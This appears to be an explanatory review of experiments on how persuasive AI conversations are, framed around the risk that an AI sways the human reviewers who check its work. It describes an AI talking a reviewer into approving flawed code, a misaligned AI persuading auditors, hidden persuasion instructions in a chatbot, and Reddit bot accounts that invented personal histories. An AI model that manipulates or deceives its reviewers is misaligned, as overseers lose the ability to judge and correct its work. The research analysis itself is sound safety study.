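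The rules of the contest probably favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and all communication was in writing. A debater with prepared answers might have done better, as might a canvasser meeting someone in person. But people usually check an AI's work by reading what it writes, so the contest may be a reasonable guide to how persuasive an AI's explanations could be.

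### Whether the conversation itself adds anything

A conversation lets an AI answer objections, but the strong effect of a single message in *Just the Facts* suggests that this may matter less than one would expect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared messages and conversations directly in two experiments, on immigration and on school teaching, with about 1,800 Americans in each. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view in one of four ways:

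1. It wrote one general message.
2. It wrote one message based on the person's background and beliefs.
3. It argued with the person over six turns.
4. It conducted a six-turn "motivational interview", asking questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

Most of these versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the personalised message nor the six-turn argument did clearly better than the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and had no detectable effect on views about immigration. It gave people no new information, so its poor performance fits the view that evidence accounts for most of the persuasion.

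Yet the 2025 study of persuasion levers found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive.

A modest benefit from conversation would be consistent with all three studies, even though two of the results appear to conflict. A gain of 41 to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be only one or two points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they could have missed a gain of that size. In *Just the Facts*, the full conversation was about a quarter more persuasive than the single message, although that difference could be due to chance.

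Conversations may persuade more than static messages partly because people read more in them. The conversations in the levers study lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. To test whether exchanging messages has its own effect, researchers would need to give people who only read a message as many relevant claims as people who have a conversation.

A conversation may also hold people's attention. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the levers studies, wrote in a reply published by Temple Law that facts are the best way to change attitudes durably when people are paying attention, and that other methods are needed when they are not. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and most were paid, so they were probably more attentive than people who see a political message by chance.

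### Trust, and the feeling that arguing is pointless

People may also find an argument more convincing because an AI makes it. Costello and colleagues combined three conspiracy experiments and found that the conversations lowered people's confidence in the conspiracy theory by about two more points for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But even people with fairly low trust lowered their confidence by about 11 points more than the control group, so people do not seem to need much trust in AI to find the evidence persuasive.

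*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) gives trust a larger role. It reports that people were easier to persuade if they trusted AI models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, and enjoyed thinking more. Their convictions tended to stay close to where they started, even after they heard the AI's arguments repeatedly. These findings compare people who already differed in these traits, so they cannot show that trust itself made the arguments persuasive.

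A more direct test of whether people are deferring to machines is to change what they think they are talking to. Waldron describes an experiment in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was a human expert. If deference to machines had caused the original effect, the effect should have mostly disappeared in this experiment.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) used a similar method but found a different result. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

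Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. With less reason to defend their own view, they became more open to the opposing one.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. One compared an AI with a human expert, whom people might defer to, while the other compared it with an ordinary participant. The topics also differed, and few people have strong convictions about when to exercise. Believing that an AI cannot be persuaded may matter most when people care little about the question, though nobody has yet tested this across the same range of topics.

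The label can't explain all of the AI's success against human persuaders either, because people in that contest did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Some may have guessed from the length and speed of the replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these features could also have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. People talking to the slower human debaters had a minute and a half between replies to reconsider.

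A person reviewing an AI's work who thinks it will never concede may stop raising objections, and then read its explanation less critically. She might do better to write down her objections even if she doesn't expect the AI to accept them, because their purpose is to test the explanation rather than to persuade the AI.

### Many claims or the right ones

The remaining disagreement is whether an AI persuades by answering the right point or by making many. Longer replies often do more of both. In an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from human persuaders. It also recommended specific universities and vegan brands, practical details that could remove a real obstacle.

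*Just the Facts* seems to favour relevance over length. When the researchers told the AI to be brief, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. In the contest with human persuaders, however, the AI became clearly less persuasive when it had to write shorter replies more slowly.

One reason for the difference is that the brief AI in *Just the Facts* still wrote a lot. The constrained AI in the contest wrote only about 350 words per conversation, down from about 1,900, as estimated by multiplying the length of a typical reply by the number of turns.

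| | Words in the AI's replies | Claims per conversation | Change in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief AI in *Just the Facts* | Cut by about half | 26 to 18 | No detectable loss |
| Constrained AI in the contest | Cut by about four fifths | 37 to 12 | Loss of 4.2 |

The size of the cut may be enough to explain the results. A rough calculation can assume that equal percentage cuts in the number of claims cause equal losses in points. If a cut from 37 claims to 12 causes a loss of 4.2 points, a cut from 26 to 18 should cause a loss of about 1.5. The results of *Just the Facts* point toward a small gain but are barely compatible with a loss of that size. The calculation is rough because the studies counted claims differently and covered different topics.

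Under the instructions in *Just the Facts*, the AI became briefer mostly by cutting friendly remarks and other social material, and it kept most of its evidence. The constrained AI had too little space to keep that much evidence, and it was also much slower. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, it is unknown how much of the loss came from each.

The topic may matter too, since the number of relevant claims could make more difference for policies than for conspiracy theories. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory because of one odd photograph may change their mind after one good explanation of the photograph. A policy such as a new tax has many costs and benefits, and a person may need to hear about several before their overall opinion changes.

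There is good evidence that the number of claims matters in political arguments. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders in the contest, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and it predicted the effect better than the number of words did. But the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only about four or five. The constrained AI made 12 and persuaded people no better, so the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose them well.

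Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim could add a little to the case, or a longer list could improve the odds of including the point that convinces a particular person. Being persuaded for either reason can be sensible if the claims are true and relevant. But people may also take a long list as a sign that the case must be strong. An AI can write a long list for either side of a question, as it did in the election experiments, so the length of the list is weak evidence of which side is right.

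## Whether firmer positions move less

If people defend their convictions, those with the firmest positions should move least, but firmness should matter much less if people mostly lack good counterevidence, as Costello and colleagues argue. The effect of firmness seems to depend on how researchers measure it. People who begin very sure of a conspiracy theory move about as far as people who begin less sure, while those who call the theory important to their view of the world probably move somewhat less. Moral conviction may matter too, but there is much less evidence about it from conversations with AI.

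### Why the firmest believers can appear to move most

The obvious method of grouping people by their first rating and comparing how much each group changed can give badly wrong results. Suppose each person's confidence in some claim averages 80 from day to day, but on the day of the first rating half of them happen to answer 70 and the other half 90. A conversation then lowers everyone's average by 5 points, so both groups average 75 afterwards.

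| First answer | Average change after the conversation | Average change in a control group | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | -15 | -10 | -5 |
| 70 | +5 | +10 | -5 |

Without the control group, the conversation seems to have made the firmest believers less sure and the doubters more doubtful, although it had the same effect on both. The apparent difference is again regression to the mean. Researchers avoid this mistake with an interaction test, which checks whether the gap between the conversation and control groups changes with firmness.

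Interaction tests need a lot of people. If researchers split a study in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves is about twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference half the size of the overall effect therefore takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect. Most of the studies below are too small for that, so finding no difference is often weak evidence that firmness doesn't matter.

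Answers at the ends of the scale are also hard to interpret. Someone who answers 100 can only go down, so a careless second answer looks like persuasion. Real persuasion can also go unrecorded, because someone who is more than sure enough to answer 100 can lose some confidence and still answer 100.

### Extremity and certainty

In the conspiracy experiments, a single rating measures both how extreme a belief is and how sure the person is of it. Confidence fell at every starting level in *Just the Facts*, even among the most convinced fifth. In the second study, which had a control group, the estimated effect was 14.1 points for people who started one standard deviation below the average and 12.3 points for those who started one above it.

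That small gap could easily be chance, and the study could not rule out a gap of up to about 7 points. But the two experiments from 2024 also found almost no difference, and the larger one was precise enough to make a gap of more than about 4 points unlikely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the data from those experiments in September 2026, leaving 2,044 believers in the main analyses. They still report an effect among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

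In the first study in *Just the Facts*, which had no control group, the firmest believers appeared to move slightly more. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, which did not appear in any of the three experiments that had a control group.

Firm believers moved as many points as others, which is surprising because, by Bayes' rule, the same evidence should move a nearly certain person fewer points. Someone who falls from 65 to 52 has treated the AI's case as about 1.7 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. For a fall from 95 to 82, also 13 points, the ratio is about four. The most convinced people may have found the evidence stronger, perhaps because more of what they believed was mistaken. More likely, they did not mean "95" as a literal probability.

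Political attitudes may behave differently. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion about universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone. When an AI openly argued against people's views in a single conversation, those who started further from the midpoint may have moved less, but this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. When an AI slipped arguments into ordinary conversations over eight weeks, distance from the midpoint made no difference. However, the hidden arguments had an average effect of only 0.034 standard deviations, so there was hardly any movement to compare.

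The researchers chose this policy partly because few Americans were likely to have settled views on it, so even people who gave extreme answers may not have held firm views.

### Importance, friends and earlier arguments

Importance predicts how far people move better than certainty does. In the first study in *Just the Facts*, 320 people who had called their theory very or extremely important to their beliefs talked with one of the seven versions of the AI that used evidence, and their confidence fell by 8.0 points on average. In the second study, the effect relative to the control group was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory this important and 14.7 points among everyone else.

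The difference in the second study could be due to chance, partly because the control group included only 56 people who considered their theory this important. But a similar pattern appeared among 1,301 people in the larger of the two 2024 experiments, where chance is an unlikely explanation. Caring more about a theory therefore probably makes people harder to persuade, although those who cared most still moved about two thirds as far as the rest.

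In the second study, Costello and colleagues also asked people whether their friends and family agreed with the theory, and what they themselves had thought of arguments against it. The table shows the estimated effect of a full conversation, compared with the control conversation, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each measure.

| Measure taken before the conversation | Effect when low, in points | Effect when high, in points |
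|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the theory | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| Importance of the theory | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Agreement among friends and family | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Past exposure to counterarguments | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Thought past counterarguments were weak | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Had seriously considered being wrong | 10.7 | 16.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Caution is warranted because even a difference that remained significant after the adjustment did not replicate. In the same study, women moved about 8 points more than men, but this difference did not appear in either of the 2024 experiments, which used almost the same procedure.

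People whose friends and family share their position may move less. Among the quarter of participants with the most such support, a full conversation lowered confidence by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points for participants as a whole. The pattern was clearer among people who read a single message from the AI, where the effect fell from about 13 points when few friends and relatives agreed to 6 when many did. The effect of a message also fell by a similar amount when the position was important to the person. This might mean that a conversation can overcome resistance that a message cannot, but the differences between the two formats could be due to chance.

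Past exposure to counterarguments made little difference to how much people's beliefs shifted. This is surprising because people who have heard the case against their theory should have less to learn from an AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that the rebuttals people had heard were mostly generic. They also measured only how many counterarguments people remembered hearing, not how good those arguments were.

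People who thought the earlier arguments were weak seemed to move less. They may have had a habit of dismissing unwelcome evidence. But some of them may have believed theories closer to the truth, in which case the arguments against those theories really were weak.

A person's general attitude to evidence may matter as much as how firmly they hold a particular belief. In one of the 2024 experiments, the effect was about 20 points among people who scored high on willingness to revise their beliefs and 12 points among those who scored low. The researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have called themselves open-minded because they had changed their minds.

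These comparisons cannot separate motivated reasoning from the effect of people's other beliefs, because nobody randomly assigned people to care about a theory or to have friends who believed it.

### Divisive topics

Other researchers have compared topics instead of people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person online for about ten minutes. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a topic and side at random.

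Before the experiment, 60 Americans rated the topics, and the researchers divided 30 of the topics into three groups by average strength of opinion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists whether to keep the penny in circulation as a low-strength topic, the use of animals in research as a medium-strength topic, and the use of race in college admissions as a high-strength topic.

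Across all topics, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal details than when it was a human without them. On high-strength topics, the estimated increase was 64% and not statistically significant.

These results don't show that people with strong opinions resisted the AI. There were only 50 debates with each kind of opponent in each group of topics, and the plausible range for high-strength topics ran from a 15% decrease in the odds to a 216% increase, which includes the overall figure of 81%. The AI was also being compared with a human opponent, so even a clear result of zero would have meant only that the two were equally persuasive on those topics, and both might have changed many minds.

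Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them. In *Author Correction* (2026), they explained that this result came from a calculation error and that the difference could be due to chance.

### Moral conviction

Skitka and colleagues found that researchers have to ask each person directly whether a view is a moral conviction, so sorting by topic cannot show whether moral conviction makes people harder to persuade. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Costello and colleagues asked participants this.

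In their review of attitude strength, Petty and colleagues report that moral conviction, certainty and importance each separately predict resistance to persuasion, according to the summary in Conway's (2025) University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*. But a message that addresses the basis of a strong attitude can still change it a little. Someone who opposes a policy because they think it is morally wrong might therefore respond more to a moral argument than to evidence about its results.

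The capital punishment experiment by Guess and Coppock fits this idea because evidence about deterrence changed opponents' beliefs but barely changed their support for the death penalty. But it did not compare people with stronger and weaker moral convictions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people less when instructed to appeal to their moral values than when instructed to use facts. That result is an average over all participants, including people who did not see the issue as a moral one, so the moral appeals may still have worked better on those who did. A direct test would first measure each person's moral conviction and then randomly assign them to hear facts or moral arguments.

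Most reviews of AI output concern facts, such as whether a program works. Moral conviction is more likely to matter when a reviewer judges whether an answer is acceptable. She could accept every fact in the AI's explanation and still reject the answer without ignoring evidence.

### Beliefs about a stolen election

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election is a hard test because it combines high confidence with party loyalty and often moral anger. Two studies seem to give opposite results, though neither conclusion is secure. Conway found that people did not move, while Hopkins and colleagues report that the firmest believers moved most.

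Conway recruited 25 people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen of them had a three-round conversation about fraud with ChatGPT, and the other ten discussed the best genre of music. Among those who discussed fraud, average confidence in their view of the election was 81.7 before the conversation and 81.9 after it. Most did not change their rating, though one person's fell by 40 points and another's rose by 20.

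Conway suggests that moral conviction, party identity and certainty kept these beliefs from shifting. But with only 15 people, the result is compatible with an average fall of nearly 8 points. The thesis also inferred moral conviction from the topic instead of measuring it. People who talked about music barely moved either, although few people see a favourite genre as a moral matter. Conway attributes this to their almost complete certainty about their taste, with an average confidence of 98.

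The conversations may be a better explanation. Conway designed the AI to encourage reflection without directly challenging people, and some participants noticed the lack of evidence. One complained that the "AI never gave me any facts to review and ponder". Since AI persuasion seems to depend heavily on evidence, the same conversations might have failed with less committed people too.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran two much larger experiments before the 2024 election, with about 1,800 Republicans who believed claims of fraud (*Dialogues on Democracy*, 2026). In the first, an AI addressed the evidence behind each person's claim, tailored its arguments to the person's values, or said the claim was false without giving reasons. The second compared the evidence-based conversation with one in which the AI gave no reasons and with a control conversation about cats and dogs.

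In the second experiment, the evidence-based conversation lowered people's confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points and their belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 3.6 points, compared with the control group. Both effects were much smaller than the 10.6-point drop that the 2024 study found for theories about the same election. Party loyalty may have made these Republicans harder to persuade, though other differences between the samples could also explain the gap. Appealing to people's values worked no better than answering their evidence.

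The summary of the paper says that participants with the strongest initial belief in fraud showed the largest decreases. The detailed results in the supplement give little support to the idea that the conversations worked better on them:

- Most of the interaction tests found no clear relationship between initial belief and the effect of the conversation.
- One test in the first experiment pointed the other way. For every 10 extra points of initial belief that fraud had changed the outcome, the evidence-based conversation was about 1.4 points less effective.
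- In the first experiment, confidence in their own claim fell by 6.2 points among the firmest believers, whom the researchers call "die-hards", and by about 2.8 among the others. In the second, the order was reversed, with falls of 2.9 and 5.2. Both differences could be chance.

Hopkins and colleagues also report that, whichever conversation people had, those who began with weaker beliefs in fraud tended to become more convinced and those who began with stronger beliefs tended to become less convinced. The same pattern appears in the example of people who answer 70 or 90 at random. The evidence-based conversations reduced belief in fraud on average, but the experiments do not show that these conversations worked best on the firmest believers.

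### Whether a conversation can make a position firmer

All these conversations challenged what people believed, but an AI might instead agree with someone and leave them surer than before. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers randomly assigned the model to weaken a person's view, strengthen it or discuss something non-political. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen a view had no detectable effect on confidence.

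This is evidence against the fear that any political conversation with an AI will harden people's opinions. But it does not show that agreement is harmless, because an increase in confidence is harder to detect than a decrease. Suppose a perfect reasoner is 90% sure of a claim. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true would raise their confidence by about 5 points, to 95%, while equally strong evidence against it would lower their confidence by about 8 points, to 82%.

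People also tend to know the arguments for their own side already, so an AI that agrees with them has less to add. It might have much more to add on an unfamiliar question. A reviewer who is 60% sure that new code is safe has plenty of room to become more confident, and may never have heard the arguments that it is safe. If the AI gives her only those arguments, she could become far too sure of a mistaken verdict without feeling that anyone had persuaded her. The experiment on familiar political issues did not test this.

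People can also harden a position by defending it. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants tended to move toward the side they had argued for, except when they faced GPT-4 equipped with their personal details. The researchers call this a backfire reaction, but participants had not chosen their sides, so many were moving toward a view they did not hold at the start. Self-persuasion is a plausible explanation, as it was for the students who wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees. Regression to the mean does not plausibly explain the shift, because random assignment made people about equally likely to start on either side.

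A reviewer assigned to argue against an AI's answer might likewise come to believe her own objections, even unsound ones.

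## Whether the change lasts and alters what people do

Most of the changes described so far are in ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation. These ratings mostly drift back within months, and the best test of ordinary use found that chatbots had very little influence. Both findings fit the idea that conversations change people's answers more than their convictions. Someone who has just read dozens of claims in favour of a tax may answer 60 instead of 45 because the claims are fresh in her mind, then return to 45 once she forgets them. But an AI can also get people to act straight after a conversation, sometimes without changing their minds, which this explanation would not predict.

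### Ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI models and skilled human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 did so, a median of ten months after their conversations. The table compares the effects of the same conversations as measured originally and at follow-up, relative to the control conversation.

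| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation, in points | Effect at the follow-up, in points | Plausible range at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | -1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the humans about 5%, but the humans' later effect is too uncertain for this difference to mean much.

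Hackenburg and colleagues argue that careless answers, or a wish to please the researchers, cannot easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not apply to the 11 points that disappeared. We cannot tell from the follow-up whether people forgot the AI's claims, later heard the other side, or never really believed the answer they gave.

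This average could mean that nearly everyone kept a small part of the change, or that about one person in seven kept all of it. In the second case, the conversations changed some people's convictions, at least for most of a year.

In the follow-up, the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans' effect. This weakens the suspicion that the AI may have persuaded people because its long, rapid replies left them little time to think of objections, since opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner.

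Earlier studies followed up with participants sooner, after one month in the 2025 study of persuasion levers and after two months in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the 2024 conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% and that the reduction persisted at the follow-up.

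The longer delay probably does not fully explain why the contest's effects faded so much more. They fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months. If they shrank by the same proportion every month, about 68% would have remained after two months. At that rate, the 20% reduction in conspiracy belief would have shrunk to about 14%.

Whether a change lasts may also depend on the kind of position. Someone who learns why a photograph looked suspicious has little reason to return to the old explanation, but someone with a new opinion about a tax will keep hearing about it from friends and the news. People may also have found it easier to remember the AI's answers to their own reasons in the conspiracy experiments than the dozens of claims it made in the contest. These are guesses, because the studies also used different models and procedures. Changes can last for positions other than conspiracy beliefs,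 since the small effects of deep canvassing on attitudes to immigrants were still there after about four and a half months.

### Acting without a change of mind

A change in behaviour might seem better evidence of a changed conviction than a change in a rating. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured behaviour, with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

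The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. In the first experiment, an AI with instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI with other instructions. Yet the two raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

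- Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.
- Leading people through a series of increasingly specific promises, a method close to the foot-in-the-door technique, raised signing by 20.6 points.
- Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points.
- Letting the AI combine all the methods worked best, at 23.7 points.

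Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing petitions was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With only 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so they do not show that people signed petitions they disagreed with.

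A further analysis suggests why the two effects differed. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Many of the people who signed because of the AI therefore already agreed with the cause, and the AI got them to act on it. So a change in behaviour is not a reliable sign of a changed conviction. Likewise, an AI could get a reviewer who already leans toward approving its work to approve it sooner, without answering any of her doubts.

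Beliefs can also change without much effect on behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. But only the conversations in which the AI argued against a theory had much effect on the mock social media posts people then wrote.

The contest with skilled human persuaders included a test with real money. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised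 it by 21.3 pence.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on this second donation. The AI's advantage over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, which could be due to chance.

Linch objects that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, so the result may not hold for larger gifts. This seems right, as people may give away most of a small bonus without much thought but consider a monthly payment carefully. The experiment does show that the effects of an act can outlast the state of mind behind it, since the charity had already received people's first donations by the autumn, whatever they felt about it then.

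### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues wanted to know how much an AI could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. They used the chatbot for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, which was meant to help them get to know and trust it.

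The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

1. For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation.
2. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction.
3. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

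Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits easily into talk about jobs, money and automation, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the first group had seen at least one mention, though the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

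| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1, possibly zero | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden instruction, partly because so many people never saw a hidden argument. But that cannot fully explain the gap. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

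Another reason is that the hidden arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. If AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of relevant information, a passing remark should have little effect.

The comparison also favoured the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. The estimated effect of receiving a hidden argument was 0.14 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for one in the day before that survey, and 0.087 among those with an opening in the previous week. People with more recent openings may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the effect of hidden arguments wearing off within days.

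The tenfold difference therefore compares a fresh effect with one that had probably faded. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect. Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted, but other results allow a rough guess. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect had faded as much, it would still have been about six times that of the hidden arguments. If it had faded as much as the AI's effect in the ten-month follow-up, about 0.05 would have remained, slightly more than the effect of the hidden arguments.

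People in the first group, whose chatbot used hidden persuasion, were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they did not use it less during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. But participants knew from the start that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users. The experiment also did not test what would happen if a company trained a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions.

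### Repeating an open conversation

Several open conversations might have a more lasting effect than one. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 770 Italian adults had four conversations with the same AI model, one a week. Each person kept to one topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how strong their initial arguments still were and how much the AI had changed their views.

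Convictions mostly stayed put, according to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, yet many people said that the conversations had changed their opinions to some extent. This looks like good support for the idea that conversations move answers more than convictions, but the study is a poor test of it:

- People first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study could not detect any change that this conversation had caused.
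- There was no control conversation.
- The researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to persuade them of a particular conclusion.
- Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 are in the final data, and those who disliked being challenged may have been the first to leave.
- People's own reports of whether their views have changed are unreliable, as Jordan and colleagues found.

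The study therefore leaves open whether repeated conversations can keep a change from fading.

### The dispute over real-world influence

Sceptics accept that AI can change people's answers in an experiment but doubt that this gives it much power elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. The field experiment supports this view. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models were about elections or voting.

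In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and it concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

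Tadepalli's evidence about chatbots is more relevant. One campaign used them to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, so two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted had a long conversation. Even if the AI moved three people by ten points each, the average across all 1,000 would change by only 0.03 points.

But low response rates also limit human campaigners. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If that is right, an AI campaign could have a modest advantage even though most people would ignore it.

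AI can also be persuasive outside a paid experiment when people want to talk. Linch describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum Change My View. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of ordinary users. Some invented personal histories (one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor), so the lies may explain part of their success. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the wider world, and judges that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between a typical person's and a typical professional's.

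The two sides agree that AI is persuasive once someone is paying attention, but that most people have no reason to pay attention to it for long. A reviewer does, because reading what the AI writes is part of the job. In their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI whose goals differ from its developers' might try to persuade the people who audit AI systems.

A reviewer also usually decides straight after reading, so an AI can affect her decision even if its influence doesn't last. The effect right after a conversation is therefore a better guide to this risk than the effect ten months later, although judgements about code may be easier or harder to move than opinions about policy. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that some code contains a flaw, and she blocks anything she thinks is more likely than not to be flawed. If an AI's explanation lowers her confidence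 by 12.9 points, to about 47%, she will approve the code. Ten months later she may be back at 58%, which would lead her to block it, but the code will already have been in use for most of a year.

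## Whether people move toward the truth or toward the better persuader

An AI that talks a reviewer into approving code does no harm if it succeeds only when the code is safe. Suppose she has doubts about 100 safe pieces of code and 100 flawed ones, and an AI argues for all of them. If it persuades her to approve 50 safe pieces and 10 flawed ones, 83% of the code she approves is safe. If she approves 45 flawed pieces instead of 10, only 53% is safe, hardly better than approving code at random. Her reliability depends on how much more often sound arguments persuade her than unsound ones.

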